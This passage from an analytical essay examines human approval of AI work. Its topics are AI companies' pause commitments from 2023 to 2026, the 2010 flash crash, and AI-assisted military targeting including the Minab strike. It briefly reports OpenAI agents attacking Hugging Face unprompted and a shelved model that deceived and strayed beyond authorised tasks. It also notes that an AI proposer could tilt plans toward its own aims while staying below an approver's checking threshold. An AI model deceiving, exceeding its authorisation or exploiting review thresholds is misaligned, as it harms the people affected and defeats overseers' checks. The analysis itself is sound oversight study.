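| Another way of doing the work | Required, with a tested plan for moving to it | Not mentioned |

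A robot arm can reach a "safe state" by stopping. It's harder to say what a safe state would be for a benefits office that has let go of the staff who used to assess claims. The office could stop the AI system and comply with Article 14, but nobody would get their money that week. Article 15 of the same act mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make an AI system robust. Neither article requires the office to keep people who can assess claims.

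Article 14 is still useful. A manager who thinks an AI system has ranked a job applicant unfairly can read the application herself, so she needs only the right to override the ranking. But she needs a fallback if she wants to reject the system's work altogether. Article 14 wouldn't cover many AI-drafted plans anyway, because it applies only to uses the act classes as high-risk, and drafting a city's budget isn't one of them.

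### Promising to reject an AI-drafted plan

A council might announce that it will reject any AI-drafted budget that breaks certain rules. If its finance staff could no longer write a budget, and rejecting the AI's draft would mean starting the year without one, the council would be like a government facing a failing bank. The official who submits the draft would have little reason to take the announcement seriously.

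It would do better to work on its fallback. In the setter model, if an approver's ideal is 50 and her fallback is 0, her vow to reject anything above 60 is empty. If she can raise her fallback to 40, 60 is the most she will accept, and she doesn't need the vow. Judging by Credit Suisse, she should also test the fallback before she needs it. For instance, a council could have its staff write one department's budget without AI every year to find out what goes wrong.

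Farhi and Tirole's model also suggests that if every city depends on the same AI planner, each has a reason to let the national government deal with a collapse of the supplier. The government will be under great pressure to keep the planner running, so a city that has paid for its own fallback will have spent money on something it didn't need. If only one city depended on the planner, it would probably have to cope alone.

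The analogy with banks fails in several ways, most importantly because the council has more chances to build a reputation for refusing. Financial crises are rare and refusing a rescue can be ruinous, so a government can seldom show that it will refuse. A council may see dozens of AI-drafted plans a year, and it could reject most of them with only a few weeks' delay. It could soon show that it is willing to reject minor plans, though that might not convince anyone that it would reject the annual budget.

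A promise to refuse is also useful only if it changes what somebody does beforehand. Banks that expect a rescue take more risk because they profit from the risk. An official who wants a plan approved, or a supplier who wants to keep a contract, may also respond to incentives. If an AI system simply follows its instructions, the council's threat to reject a plan won't improve the draft unless someone puts the council's rules in those instructions.

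Finally, banks' bail-in bonds pay a higher interest rate to investors who agree to bear losses. When a council rejects a plan and a service stops, the loss falls on residents who never agreed to bear it. The nearest equivalent would be to make the supplier pay a deposit when it signs the contract. The council could then spend the deposit on temporary staff if it decided to leave.

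## AI companies' promises to stop, 2023 to 2026

Like governments' promises not to rescue banks, AI companies' promises to stop get harder to keep when the companies have to act on them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. This required little of the company then, because its models were far from the limits it had set. By 2026 some were close to those limits, and Anthropic was using them to build the next ones.

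An AI company owns its model, so no supplier can overcharge the company for it the way Roscosmos may have overcharged NASA. Stopping hurts the company mainly because its rivals carry on.

### The wording

Anthropic's promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework.

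| Date | Company | Commitment | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Its models outgrow its ability to follow the required safety procedures |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "we may adjust our requirements" | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pursue one set of safeguards alone and recommend a more ambitious set to the whole industry | None |
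| April 2026 | Anthropic | "remain free to take measures such as pausing" | Anthropic thinks it appropriate |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | "we would stop" | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely |

The 2023 wording appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and the last entry comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The trigger for stopping was at first a test that outsiders could at least try to check, but over three years it became the company's own judgement.

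Anthropic had already loosened smaller requirements. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy change log that it finished one round of safety tests three days late in 2024 and then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, such as avoiding rushed tests, but each made a requirement easier to meet around the time the requirement applied.

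The main change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had been slow to act on safety, and that no company could provide some of the stricter safeguards alone. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". TIME reported that the new policy still promised a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

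Anthropic's promise looks a lot like an example of Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency, where a plan that was best when announced is no longer best to follow once others have acted on it. Anthropic had hoped its policy would influence rivals and lawmakers, and to some extent it did. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and California, New York and the EU later began to require safety frameworks. Anthropic could drop its promise in 2026 without undoing these changes.

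Anthropic had also learned that the thresholds were vaguer and governments slower than it expected. Changing a policy in response to new facts can be sensible, and it differs from time inconsistency, which can defeat a promise even when nothing unexpected happens. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. Because of this clause, it is unfair to call version 3.0 a simple breach of promise, but the promise never protected anyone against the most likely reason for abandoning it, which was that rivals wouldn't make similar commitments.

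The timing of version 3.0 adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic published it two weeks after a judgment about its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February the company judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out. However, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals, not automatically to pause, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

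Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, which had also begun with high principles and then needed investors' money. Some critics had expected no better. Commenters on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, had ever believed in the policy. The promise would have had little effect on rivals and governments if they had shared his doubts.

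Under OpenAI's clause, before relaxing its safeguards, the company would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival, which demands little if the rival is very careless. If every company reserves a similar right, one careless company can give all the others a reason to loosen their rules.

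### How much Anthropic relies on Claude

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing for the figure in its title. According to the filing, each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

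None of these figures measures what Anthropic would lose without Claude. Engineers could write some of the code themselves, and 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a better guide, METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7.

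Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same pace. If Anthropic stopped using AI in its research and the rival didn't, Anthropic would slow to 59% (1/1.7) of its former pace. It would lose its lead in a little over seven months, or sooner if its researchers were out of practice at working without AI.

Anthropic's policy treats a model that can do AI research as especially risky, but the company's researchers would also badly miss such a model. In April Anthropic clarified that one of its thresholds meant AI doubling the overall rate of AI progress. A multiplier of 1.7 is close to that, if the two measures use comparable baselines. Stopping has therefore become harder as the reasons for stopping have grown stronger.

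### Three refusals in autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower AI development. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. Another was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage.

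Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

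Anthropic's refusals followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

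| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Training delay | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company held back | A planned release | Pretraining of its next model | Its newest model, for capabilities research |
| What carried on | Sales of older models and work on a successor | Research and sales of existing models | Research with the previous model |
| Length | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | At least six weeks | 14 days for each frontier model |
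| Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities | None published | 2 to 3 days | About 2 to 4 weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up |

The estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median effect of the training delay at only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

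A wait takes less than its full length out of progress because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them g times as fast, a wait of w days costs

**lost progress = w × (1 − 1/g).**

If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting 14 days to use it delays research by 2.3 days, or 14 days over six generations of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers six generations an optimistic guess at how many remain before AI becomes far more dangerous. Even if Anthropic stopped all research during each wait, six waits would add only 12 weeks.

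Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They also pointed out that Amodei had spoken of needing an extra year or two.

### What the refusals cost

OpenAI lost whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned before its successor arrived. But it had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or strays beyond its task, and the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed the company. Still, OpenAI gave up a release after paying to train the model, which makes this the most convincing of the three refusals.

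Anthropic's investors seem to have expected the training delay to cost the company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

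Moving staff may set Anthropic back more than postponing a training run. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those people can't work on new capabilities in the meantime, whereas a postponed run can start later with better methods.

Even a company that cared only about profit might have paused in Anthropic's position, because several groups could have made trouble for it if it had done nothing. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and a coalition had declared it unsafe. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for new restrictions were growing as power was about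 to shift in Washington. The government had also shown in June that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market.

It's also hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic gave up anything. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Nothing published so far settles the question.

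### What a cheap refusal can prove

Suppose one company would accept a loss of 100 to avoid a dangerous release, and another would accept only 10. Both would carry out a pause that costs 3, so observers couldn't use that pause to tell them apart. If the pause also brings 5 in goodwill, even a company that doesn't care about safety will carry it out. Only a pause with a net cost above 10 would distinguish the first company from the second.

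The autumn pauses are therefore poor evidence that either company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on. But they show that managers can hold back a model or a training run when their staff think the safeguards aren't good enough. A company that had never done this might find it much harder in an emergency. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice, although research with last month's model is poor preparation for research without AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

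January will be a better test of Anthropic's willingness to wait. Amodei says the company will postpone training again if it isn't satisfied with its progress. A second delay would probably bring less praise than the first and give rivals more time to get ahead.

### What would bind a company

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun. Evaluators could answer the question about the training delay by checking which runs Anthropic had scheduled and when. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These checks help outsiders discover broken promises, but they don't force the company to keep its promises.

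A company can avoid much of the cost of pausing by promising to pause if its rivals also pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Suppose a pause costs a company 10 in delayed sales. If only one company pauses, it also loses customers worth 50 to its rival. Each company values the extra safety at 30 if both pause and at 5 if only one does. The table shows the first company's gain or loss compared with neither pausing.

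| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 20 | −55 |
| Company carries on | 55 | 0 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to no pause, but each does even better if it keeps working while the other pauses. An agreement between them will therefore fail if either can cheat unnoticed. Suppose the pause is due to last ten weeks and evaluators would expose cheating after one week. The honest company would then resume work, and the cheating company would have gained perhaps a tenth of the customers, worth 5, instead of the 20 it could have had by waiting. Fast verification can make a matching promise worth keeping even without a fine.

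Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

A law could make every US company wait, and in the example a fine above 35 would remove the reward for breaking a pause that a rival was keeping. Amodei wants Congress to consider a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, and to let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish a fuller policy proposal on the pace of AI development in January 2027. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself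 and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability alone doesn't give companies strong enough incentives.

If a law relied on danger thresholds, experts would still disagree about whether a model had crossed one, which is the problem that undermined Anthropic's policy. Lifland expects such disputes but would rather let the government decide than trust companies to judge their own products. He prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could probably measure more easily than how dangerous a model is.

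US law can't bind Chinese companies. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

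## Decisions faster than people: the 2010 flash crash and AI-assisted targeting

Anthropic could put off a training run for six weeks because nothing forced it to decide sooner. Even the House of Representatives and the Greek government had days to answer. In electronic trading and in war, an answer that comes a minute late may be useless. *Decision tempo* is how quickly people must decide for their decisions to have any effect. When the tempo is high enough, an approver can have good reason to stop refusing plans, even though she keeps her full right to refuse them.

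### When checking stops paying

Suppose an AI system sends an official a plan with a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost 1,000. She can check the plan in ten minutes, and the check always finds the error if there is one. On average the check is worth 20. She should do it if

**chance of error × loss from error > minutes of checking × cost of delay per minute.**

If she loses 1 for each minute of delay, she loses 10 by checking the plan and comes out 10 ahead. If she loses 5 a minute, she loses 50 by checking and does better by approving the plan unread. She will sometimes approve a disaster that way, but over many plans she will lose less to disasters than she would have lost to delays.

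By the same inequality, the highest error rate she will leave unchecked is the cost of the check divided by the loss. That rate is 1% at the slower tempo and 5% at the faster one. If 4% of a system's plans contained such an error, she would read every plan at the slower tempo and none at the faster one. A proposer with this information could let the quality of its plans fall, or tilt them towards its own aims, without prompting a check.

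A quicker check may still be worthwhile even when each minute of delay adds a loss of 5. A 20-second check adds only about 1.7, so it is justified if it catches more than one error in twelve.

This reasoning depends on accurate numbers. If the loss of 1,000 would fall on strangers and the official counts only a tenth of it, the check is worth 2 to her, and she will skip it even when there is little hurry. The expected harm from delay can also mislead her, because an apparent shortage of time may really be a shortage of staff. If plans arrive once a minute and each takes ten minutes to read, one reader falls further and further behind, but ten readers would keep up.

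### Thirteen minutes in May

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour, in what became known as the *flash crash*. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on it that autumn. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index or insure against a fall in it.

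Markets were already nervous that day, partly about Greece's debts. The regulators described the following sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual-fund company starts a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who have been buying some of these contracts, start selling them too |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops 1.7% |
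| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| Next three minutes | The price rises by nearly 4% |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule works in a calm market, where high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders were now passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's sales target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 9,000. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

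Somebody at the fund company could have stopped the program at any time, but the worst of the fall took four and a half minutes. In that time, a person would have had to notice the fall, work out that the volume was misleading, and decide to abandon a $4.1 billion hedge. The company had approved the rule in advance and in practice had no second chance to refuse it.

Buyers for individual shares then disappeared when many trading firms' systems paused at around the same time. The firms had set them to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could look at what was happening. Some orders matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares in large companies traded for a penny while others traded for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

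### Arguments about the cause

The regulators' report put the large sell program at the start of the chain of events. Critics objected that one seller could hardly have done so much damage. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it did more than half of its selling as prices recovered. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, one trader similarly defends its own E-mini trades, saying that the price rose while it was selling. The timing is evidence against blaming the program alone, but the program could still have started the fall, since selling pushes prices down more when buyers are scarce.

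*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by the way they responded to the heavy selling, but didn't trigger it.

In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of making the market look weaker than it was by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. It is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash on 6 May, because he had switched off his order-placing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

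These accounts can all be partly true. Experts with complete trading records argued for years about an event that traders had minutes to understand, and that fact is more useful to an approver than any of the accounts.

### Why five seconds was enough

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause brought buyers back and led to the rally by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the price reached its low in the second that trading stopped and began to recover soon after it restarted. The regulators also reported that the pause had relieved the pressure.

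The five-second pause mainly broke the loop in which each sale prompted the next and gave buyers, many of them also computers, time to place orders. It was too short for a person to investigate anything.

The pause was possible because E-minis traded only on CME's electronic platform, so one piece of software could stop every buyer and seller at the same moment. Nobody lost their place to a rival by waiting. In the setter model's terms, the exchange imposed a reversion outcome of "no trade yet", which almost everyone could accept because an investor who can't sell for five seconds still owns the same contract afterwards.

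Pauses helped much less with shares, which traded on many exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but its rivals did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that slowing trading on one exchange alone had made matters worse. Orders could go to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers. Trading firms that paused individually out of caution had a similar effect, because together they left the market without buyers.

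The same precaution can therefore help or harm, depending on whether it applies to everyone. If only one approver in a fast contest is careful, the decision may just pass to someone less careful.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

The United States already had *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading across the whole market after a large fall. They did not trigger on 6 May because they required a drop of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell a little over 9% at its worst. In June 2010 the SEC approved breakers for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all US exchanges would have to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This fixed a weakness in the New York exchange's slowdown, which its rivals could ignore. The SEC later replaced these halts with price bands that move through the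 day, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

CME's five-second pause worked on 6 May, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an advisory committee's warning that five seconds might not be long enough after major news.

A pause helps more when a system malfunctions than when the world has really changed. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The index still closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March. The halts may have prevented confusion, but they couldn't restore prices, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. In 2010 no comparable news had arrived at 2:45, and prices bounced back once buyers returned.

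Circuit breakers can speed up selling if traders rush to get out before a halt. The exchanges reviewed the March 2020 halts and found that the breakers had worked as intended, and they found no clear signs of such a rush.

Exchanges can also cancel bad trades that nobody had time to check. Applicants in Niederle and Roth's job-market experiment benefited from a similar right to take back an early acceptance. Cancellation lets a market run faster than people can think without making every error permanent, but an airstrike cannot be undone.

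### Twenty seconds for a name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that it said Israel's military was using to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, as summarised in Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and a high score made someone a potential target. They said the list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names at one point.

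One officer told +972 that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. He described human staff as often only a "rubber stamp" (Longreads, 2024). A source called B., quoted by Common Dreams, spoke of "just a few seconds".

The officers also said the military knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove women but couldn't distinguish a militant from any other man, including the civil defence workers whose details had reportedly gone into the system's data. By the earlier arithmetic, even a very quick check is a waste of time if it catches almost none of the errors that matter.

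The IDF, Israel's military, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one.

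A directive can exist without officers following it, so both accounts could be partly right. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets at scale. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge them without access to the military's systems. The 20 seconds is one person's estimate of his own habit and shouldn't be treated as a measured average. It is plausible, especially since a different outlet, Middle East Eye, had already quoted an Israeli officer as saying that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

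The officers told +972 that they kept the checks short because the list was very long and most people on it were of little importance. They were describing a heavy workload, which is different from facing an enemy who will escape or attack if an officer takes ten minutes over a check.

### A thousand targets in a day

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which still included Claude. Defense One (2026) stresses that Claude was only one part of the system. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, describes Claude as an extra layer of reasoning within software that combined intelligence from many sources and ranked targets.

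US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, a figure that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces to the Washington Post. US Central Command, which ran the war, reported that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days. Nobody has said how many of these targets Maven suggested.

No published review time for Maven is comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, who calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". He gave no number and was speaking as an outside analyst.

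The time a proper check would have taken is easier to estimate. The table applies the 20 seconds from Lavender and the ten minutes from the earlier example to each total.

| | Lavender's list | Iran, first day | Iran, 38 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or targets | 37,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Where the figure comes from | Unnamed officers | Press reports | US Central Command |
| Reported time per check | About 20 seconds, from one officer | None | None |
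| Work at 20 seconds each | 206 hours | 6 hours | 72 hours |
| Work at ten minutes each | 6,167 hours | 167 hours | 2,167 hours |

The US military would have needed seven people on duty around the clock to spend ten minutes reviewing each of the first day's targets. Even a three-hour review of each would have taken 3,000 hours, which 75 people could have completed in an ordinary working week before the war. Reviewers need training and security clearances, and some targets appear only at the last moment. But these are small staffing numbers for an organisation of that size, which suggests that speed alone didn't make careful review impossible.

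### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The Ukrainian outlet Focus (2026) summarises the findings of Bloomberg's investigation of the strike.

US military intelligence had for years listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images taken over almost a decade showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the neighbouring military compound. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main database planners used. Maven drew on more than 150 data sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to catch outdated or contradictory information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence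 its software caused the strike.

The staff were supposed to check the system's suggestions but had in effect left that check to the system itself. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. If so, an officer's approval would have added little unless the officer looked at information Maven had not used.

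The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to check targets for risks to civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and that the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's targets would have taken a team of ten about 17 hours each, and one person more than four working weeks.

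Officials, not Iran or an AI system, made those cuts. They decided how many people would review targets, much as an employer decides whether its staff stay in practice without AI. The evidence from Minab points to the officials who ran the process and the data they relied on. It does not suggest that Maven or Claude pursued an aim of its own.

### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want faster decisions. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away while an analyst is still checking a photograph. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Brennan reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations, said threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now took two or three seconds. A pilot who gets a false warning can usually just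 change course, so delaying warnings to check them would be foolish.

Defenders of these systems also point out that people still make the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human did so at Minab. Critics of Israel's targeting largely agree. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza and that officers signed off on individual strikes. The two sides disagree about how much thought people give a strike before approving it.

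People also make terrible mistakes when they decide quickly without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under pressure and within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. A good AI system might have identified the plane correctly.

So far, there is little sign that faster targeting has been more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can repeat this kind of error faster. He wants militaries to check the results of strikes to learn whether their tools are helping.

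The US may not have lacked speed in Iran, either. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", but the war continued. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. In terms of the earlier inequality, this would mean that they overestimated the cost of delay for many targets and so approved strikes too quickly, even by military standards.

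### When an enemy sets the clock

CME could stop all E-mini trading at once, but no authority can stop both sides in a war. If one army spends ten minutes on each decision and the other spends one, the slower army may lose launchers, aircraft or people. Both might prefer a slower war, but neither can safely slow down alone. The two AI companies that would each gain from a joint pause are in a similar position, though an outside evaluator might spot a training run in a data centre. Armies could not verify an agreement to slow down, because no inspector can see how long an enemy officer looked at a screen.

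This argument covers fewer decisions than its supporters sometimes imply, because the enemy sets the clock only for some of them.

| Decision | What sets the pace | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | The missile | No |
| Striking a mobile launcher | The launcher's crew | Minutes at most |
| Striking a low-ranking suspect at home | Mostly the attacker | Often |
| Striking a fixed building | Mostly the attacker | Usually |
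| Choosing targets for a planned first strike | The attacker | Yes |

The Minab school belongs in the last two rows. It was a building, it had been a school for years, and the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack. Anyone could have checked it in January, when a delay would have done no harm. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats the strike as a failure of law as well as intelligence. Orenstein writes, in a passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), that failing to keep intelligence on such a site current before approving a strike was itself a violation.

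The law already makes some allowance for speed. Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and according to Völkerrechtsblog, what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The duty stays the same whatever technology an army uses, so an army that has months to check a building can't use the speed of its software as an excuse for not checking it properly.

Much of the checking can happen outside the fast part of the process. An army can review its database of fixed sites in peacetime, keep an up-to-date list of schools and hospitals, and require a second person's approval for any target on the list or near a listed site. None of this slows down a strike on a launcher. The AI that speeds up targeting can also speed up checking. In the opening example, a check that took two minutes instead of ten would lose 10 at the faster tempo and still be worth 20. The Yeshiva World's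 *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. Whether this helps depends on the data. An AI checker that had read only the main database would also have approved the school as a target, because the analyst's 2019 note was stored elsewhere.

### Nuclear decisions

A nuclear attack would leave little time for a decision that could cause enormous losses. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take 15 minutes or less. Officers have to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, who may then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire back before the missiles arrive.

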